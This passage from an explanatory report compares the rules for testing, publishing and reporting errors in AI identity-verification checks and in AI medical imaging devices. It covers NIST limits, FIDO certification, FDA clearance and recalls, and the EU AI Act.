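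An operator could correct for underreporting by dividing the number of reports by the share of accepted frauds that are reported, but that share is hard to know and the estimate depends heavily on it. Three reports would imply 150 accepted frauds if 2% are reported, and 600 if 0.5% are.

In medicine, even false alarms seldom produce complaints. A healthy woman recalled after a suspicious mammogram may worry for weeks before more tests clear her, but she and the clinic will probably see the recall as a normal part of screening. A missed cancer is even less likely to lead to a prompt report. Incidents reported to the FDA are therefore more likely to involve broken equipment or a sudden injury than a wrong diagnosis.

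Random checks of past decisions could also show what share of errors goes unreported. If a sample contained 16 errors and staff or users had reported only one of them, the estimated reporting rate would be about 6%. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 30%, but even at 30%, most errors would go unreported.

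## Rules and records on testing, review and error reporting

Complaints and incident reports depend on someone noticing an error, but rules can require companies to look for errors by testing a product before they sell it and checking it again in use. US government guidelines set numerical error limits for identity checks, while medical device regulators in the US and Europe mostly judge each product separately.

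### Error limits for identity checks

NIST's current *Digital Identity Guidelines*, completed on July 31, 2025, cover people who use government information systems online. They therefore apply to federal agencies and the companies that check identities for them. A bank or delivery app can choose whether to follow them.

The table shows the limits in NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*. A database search compares an applicant's face with the faces of everyone already enrolled, to find people who have signed up under another name.

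| Check | Limit on fraud accepted | Limit on honest people refused or wrongly flagged | Independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document validation | 10% of fakes | 10% of genuine documents | Recommended |
| Face comparison | 1 in 10,000 different-person pairs | 1 in 100 same-person pairs | Required |
| Liveness detection | Under 7% of attacks | None stated | Required |
| Database search | None stated | 1 in 1,000 searches | Required |

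NIST tightened the face comparison limit from 1 false match in 1,000 because the technology had improved, according to Biometric Update. The two face comparison limits are now as strict as the goals in the US government's selfie tests, where only five of 16 products met every goal.

The document limit is far weaker, since a service can comply while accepting one fake card in ten. If 1,000 fraudsters applied with fakes that carried their own portraits, a service at that limit would accept about 100 of the cards, however good its face matching was.

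The liveness requirement protects operators more than applicants. A product that stopped nearly every attack but rejected 12% of live people would meet it.

NIST also requires that a face comparison system perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the whole population. If the system fails to match 0.6% of people overall, it may fail to match at most 0.75% of any group. Providers have to consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect accuracy, and they have to use the same threshold for everyone.

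Few tests are large enough to check this. Measuring a rate of 0.6% to within 0.15 percentage points takes about 10,000 people from the group, but the government's selfie test had 1,632 volunteers in total. In a group of 400, a system with the average error rate would fail about 2.4 people and one at the limit would fail 3, so a single volunteer's result could determine whether a provider passes.

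### Publication, human review and redress

Providers must publish their test results for document validation and at least a summary of their results for biometrics. They must also test how well their software detects deepfakes and altered images, but they share the miss rates only with agencies that use the service and request them.

The duty to publish test results is a weaker safeguard for document validation, because NIST only recommends independent testing for it but requires such testing for face comparison and liveness detection. A provider could therefore test its document software on fakes it made itself and publish the result. If those fakes were easy to spot, the software could meet the 10% limit and still accept many of the forgeries that criminals use.

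The general requirements make human review compulsory only when a database search suggests that an applicant has already enrolled under another name. A person must then confirm the match before the provider refuses the applicant, because the other record might belong to a twin. For other refusals, NIST recommends that providers offer a "trusted referee", a trained person who helps applicants unable to complete the usual process. Staff who compare faces must receive training and pass an assessment every year. NIST says the training should include relatives, twins and other lookalikes, which makes sense given how often passport officers accepted lookalikes in experiments.

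Every provider must give applicants a way to complain about a failed check, make it easy to find, and assess whether it resolves their problems. The courier whom Uber Eats removed from its platform seems to have had weaker protection.

A notice that the provider must send after a successful identity check could expose undetected errors. It goes to a postal address or phone number that the provider has validated, or in some lower-risk cases to an email address, and must explain what to do if the recipient never applied. Someone whose details a forger copied may learn of the fraud within days if the notice goes to their home address, but it won't help if it goes to a phone that the forger controls.

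### Certification and international standards

Certification by the FIDO Alliance is voluntary, so its document requirements bind only vendors that apply for it. The requirements set limits of 10% for false accepts and false rejects, but according to the text, these values "should only be seen as examples" and need further discussion. An accredited laboratory runs the tests and keeps the test images secret from the vendor.

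The laboratory must use fakes of three levels of difficulty, from crude alterations to expert copies that imitate the security features. The test excludes fakes from state-sponsored forgers or large criminal organisations with access to genuine production. The laboratory can make the fakes itself instead of obtaining real counterfeits.

The smallest permitted test is weak evidence. The laboratory needs at least 300 images of genuine documents but only 10 fakes for each type of document. A vendor that wants certification for three types could therefore face just 30 fakes. Suppose its software accepts one of them, an error rate of 3.3%. The requirements describe what appears to be the usual approximate formula for the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

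upper limit = p + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.033 + 0.064 = 9.8%

Here p is the observed error rate and n is the number of fakes. The software would pass because 9.8% is below 10%. But this formula is unreliable when there are so few errors, and an exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 17%.

The certificate covers only the automated part of a product. Vendors may use human reviewers in the service they sell, but the FIDO Alliance excludes these reviewers from the test. The laboratory's report, which gives false accept rates for each level of fake, goes to the vendor.

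ISO and IEC, which write international standards, jointly publish methods for biometric tests. ISO/IEC 19795-1 covers performance testing in general, ISO/IEC 19795-10 covers differences between demographic groups, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers liveness detection. The standards describe how to run and report a test but do not set pass marks. They are voluntary on their own, but NIST requires providers of services covered by its guidelines to follow all three.

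The FIDO Alliance took its test sizes from two rules of thumb in ISO/IEC 19795-1. The "rule of 3" gives the 3/n limit on the error rate for a test without errors. The "rule of 30" requires at least 30 observed errors for a tester to be 90% sure that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. That takes about 300 fakes for a product that accepts 10% of them, and about 300,000 comparisons for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

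### What US clearance asks of imaging software

Nearly all FDA-cleared AI devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. This route doesn't require prospective human testing (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). The manufacturer can instead run the software on stored scans with known diagnoses. Devices with no equivalent on the market can go through a separate route, De Novo, which requires independent evidence that they are safe and effective.

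Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that the 510(k) route can pass weak evidence from one product to the next. If a company shows that its software matches a product backed by poor evidence, a third company can then compare its own software with either product.

Tests on stored scans can still be good evidence. The Norwegian mammography study used a million stored exams and cancer registry data, which gave a far more precise estimate of missed cancers than a small trial could. Such tests can't measure how radiologists behave when they see the software's output, including whether they follow its mistakes.

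### How many cleared devices have published evidence

The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had passed 1,600 entries by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Two studies of earlier versions of the list give very different impressions of the evidence for the devices.

| Evidence counted | Devices that had it | Share |
|---|---|---|
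| Clinical performance study (Ren and colleagues) | 505 of 903 | 56% |
| Linked registered trial (Abulibdeh and colleagues) | 34 of 1,357 | 2.5% |
| Linked registered trial, radiology only | 3 of 1,059 | 0.3% |
| Linked trial measuring patient outcomes | 3 of 1,357 | 0.2% |

The gap comes mainly from what each team counted. Ren and colleagues looked for any reported study of a device's performance in a clinical setting, and found none for 218 devices and unclear records for another 180. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for publicly registered trials linked in the FDA's summary of each device.

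The title of Abulibdeh and colleagues' paper therefore overstates the result. The FDA's page could easily lack a link to a trial that independent researchers ran after clearance, as they did with mammography software in Sweden. The count is better evidence of what a buyer can find through official records than of how many devices anyone has tested. Still, three linked trials is very few for more than a thousand radiology devices.

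Results for separate patient groups are rarer still, and only 9 of the 34 trials reported any. Five gave results by sex, four by age and three by race or ethnicity. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials. A quarter of the trials had fewer than 100 participants, too few to measure accuracy in a small group. A hospital would usually have to run its own audit to find out whether a product misses more disease in some patient groups than in others.

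### Early recalls

Lee and colleagues checked 950 cleared AI devices against FDA recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these to diagnostic or measurement errors, a category that also includes errors in devices that don't analyse images.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices. This may be partly because many AI devices were new and had not had time for a later recall. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that about 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year and another 3.1% in the next two years combined, so the yearly risk was about twice as high in the first year. This suggests that testing before sale misses some problems that appear soon afterwards.

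It is less clear whether better testing would prevent recalls. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Their analysis adjusted for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance, but not for whether the product included hardware. This omission matters because Ren and colleagues found that recalls were far more common for products with hardware.

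The link between clinical studies and fewer recalls became much weaker when Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other differences between devices. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 7.8% among devices without a study and 2.6% among those with one. After adjustment, the estimated first-year recall risk for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty range around each estimate was much wider than the gap between them. Clinical studies may well reduce recalls, but these data are not enough to establish that they do.

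### Guidance and monitoring after sale

The FDA has been slow to complete its general guidance on AI devices. In January 2025, it published a draft that would be its first comprehensive guidance on the life cycle of these devices, from design to maintenance, according to the regulatory affairs association RAPS. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* places the final version on the FDA's "B-list", which means the agency planned to publish it "as resources permit".

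Guidance on software updates is more developed. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get planned changes approved in advance and then make them without a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The plan includes performance requirements for the changed device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, but the guidance on its contents is not binding. Advance approval could speed up useful corrections, but it also makes checks after each update more important, since breast screening software can improve at detecting cancers that radiologists find and barely change on those they miss.

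In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale. In its discussion paper, the agency suggests sorting these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the approach but warns that poorly chosen rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

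Sorting devices by independence can understate the risk of those that rely on human review. A program that drafts reports for a radiologist to approve would count as less independent than one that files them itself. But if radiologists approve most drafts without catching the errors, the two programs are nearly equally risky. A regulator would need evidence about how many errors reviewers catch before treating review as a safeguard.

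The duty to report incidents to the FDA begins only after someone notices a problem. The American College of Radiology, a professional body, also runs a voluntary registry called Assess-AI, which hospitals can use to compare software's results with radiologists' reports over time and with results at other sites. These comparisons could reveal a sudden drop in accuracy after an update or a change of scanner, but not tumours that the software and the radiologist both miss.

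Researchers who publish studies of medical AI also have checklists to follow. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, and CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging. Under both, researchers are expected to explain where their images came from and how they established the correct diagnosis. CLAIM also includes an analysis of the cases the model got wrong, which could help readers find silent errors. Journals can insist on these checklists, but a manufacturer that publishes nothing doesn't have to complete them, and neither checklist sets a minimum accuracy.

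### European law

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI imaging software in the European Union needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether products meet the law. Manufacturers must issue notices when they correct a safety problem, and national regulators publish these notices.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. It covers imaging software because that software already needs outside approval as a medical device. Manufacturers will have to meet standards for training data, accuracy, record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring after sale. The Act also says that the people overseeing a system should be made aware of automation bias. This is sensible, though experiments give little reason to think that awareness alone will prevent the bias.

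None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to August 2, 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products, and to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as identifying people remotely by their faces.

A system already on sale before its compliance date must meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Vara's stand-alone mammography software, certified in September 2026, could therefore remain exempt in private clinics as long as its design does not change significantly.

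Lawmakers disagreed about whether to keep medical devices under the Act's full requirements. Committees of the European Parliament proposed moving them to a list of products to which most of the Act does not directly apply. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued that devices would then keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that made it meaningful. Industry groups wanted a single set of rules to avoid duplication. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, said developers would face the same requirements either way, because lawmakers would copy the Act's requirements into device law.

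The European Union moved only machinery to the other list, so medical devices stayed under the Act's full requirements. But the European Commission can waive individual requirements where device law gives equal protection. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which predates this decision, would revise device law. If lawmakers adopt it, the Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

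Identity checks face much lighter rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, which picks a person out of many. The list excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so the usual comparison of a selfie with a passport photo is not high-risk. The European Union's new list of categories for outside assessors also omits these checks. Its biometric entries are remote identification, sorting people into categories and recognising emotions.

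The Act's preamble justifies leaving out verification on the grounds that it is likely to affect people's rights less than remote identification, which can scan crowds without their involvement. That is a good reason to regulate surveillance more strictly, but a weaker one for leaving verification out altogether, because someone who is wrongly refused can lose a job or access to a bank account. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions with serious effects, but it doesn't set error limits or require accuracy tests for face comparison.

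### The two sectors compared

The table compares NIST's guidelines for government identity services with the US rules for imaging software.

| | Identity checks | Medical imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The provider, plus an independent tester for face comparison and liveness | The manufacturer, whose evidence the FDA reviews |
| On whose data | Conditions, devices and users similar to those in real use | Often stored scans that the manufacturer supplies |
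| Which error rates are public | Results for documents and biometrics, with summaries allowed for biometrics | Varies by product, with no clinical study reported for many |
| Whether a person must review | Yes, before refusing a suspected duplicate; recommended in some other cases | Depends on the use for which the FDA cleared the product |
| Whether later errors must be reported | Suspected and confirmed fraud, to the agency using the service | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, to the FDA, which publishes the reports |

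Under the written rules, government identity services have a clearer duty than medical manufacturers to publish error rates, while the manufacturers have a clearer duty to report harm. Neither sector has to check a random sample of its past decisions to count undetected errors.

### Rules on paper and systems in use

A requirement is only indirect evidence of what happens to an applicant or a patient. NIST can require a complaints process that is easy to find, but only a survey of people the software rejected, or a test by people posing as applicants, would show whether applicants can find the process and whether it gets them verified. Official plans to publish results can also fail, as with the General Services Administration's missing report on five identity products.

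The system that was certified may also differ from the one in use. The FIDO Alliance requires a vendor to keep the same threshold throughout the test and to resubmit the product for certification at another setting. A bank that later loosened the threshold to reduce complaints would be using the certified software at an uncertified setting, and its applicants would have no way of knowing. Updates cause a similar problem in medicine, where a study of one version may be the only evidence for the next version.

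Full compliance with a rule doesn't prove that the rule works. For example, trained reviewers may still accept lookalikes. An agency could check whether yearly assessments help by comparing how many test impostors its staff caught before and after the assessments began.

### Should error rates be public?

The best argument for secrecy is that published error rates could help forgers pass identity checks. If a company reported that its software accepted 40% of fake cards from one state and 2% of those from another, forgers would know which state's card to copy. The Department of Homeland Security withheld detailed document error rates from its first round of tests for this reason. The FIDO Alliance also has good reason to keep its test images secret, since a vendor that knew them could tune its software to pass.

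A forger learns much less from an overall error rate, which doesn't show which fakes succeed, and he can find that out by trying them. At NIST's 10% limit, someone with five different fakes, each with an independent chance of passing, would get at least one accepted 41% of the time. Keeping the rate secret would barely slow him down, but it would prevent an agency from learning that a competing product accepted fewer than 1% of the same fakes.

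Vendors may also call their error rates trade secrets. This is a weak argument, because an error rate doesn't reveal how the software works. Their better argument is that a single figure can mislead, since it depends on which fakes the tester used. But that is a reason to publish the test conditions too, or to test every product on the same fakes, as the government's tests did.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish overall rates for both kinds of error and give the breakdown by type of forgery only to agencies and other buyers. NIST already has a similar arrangement for deepfake detection. Refusal rates for different groups of honest applicants should be public, because they would help people with darker skin or facial differences challenge a bad system but would be of little use to a forger.

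The case for secrecy is much weaker in medical imaging because there are no forgers to guard against. Protecting patients' scans doesn't require keeping a product's sensitivity secret. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA monitors devices in ways the public can't see and that missing publications don't prove poor oversight, but they object that doctors and patients can't judge the evidence for themselves.

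In medicine, publication risks penalising companies that, like HeartFlow, search hard for their own mistakes. Regulators could reduce this penalty by requiring every manufacturer to count missed findings in the same way, on a random sample of cases with independently confirmed diagnoses.
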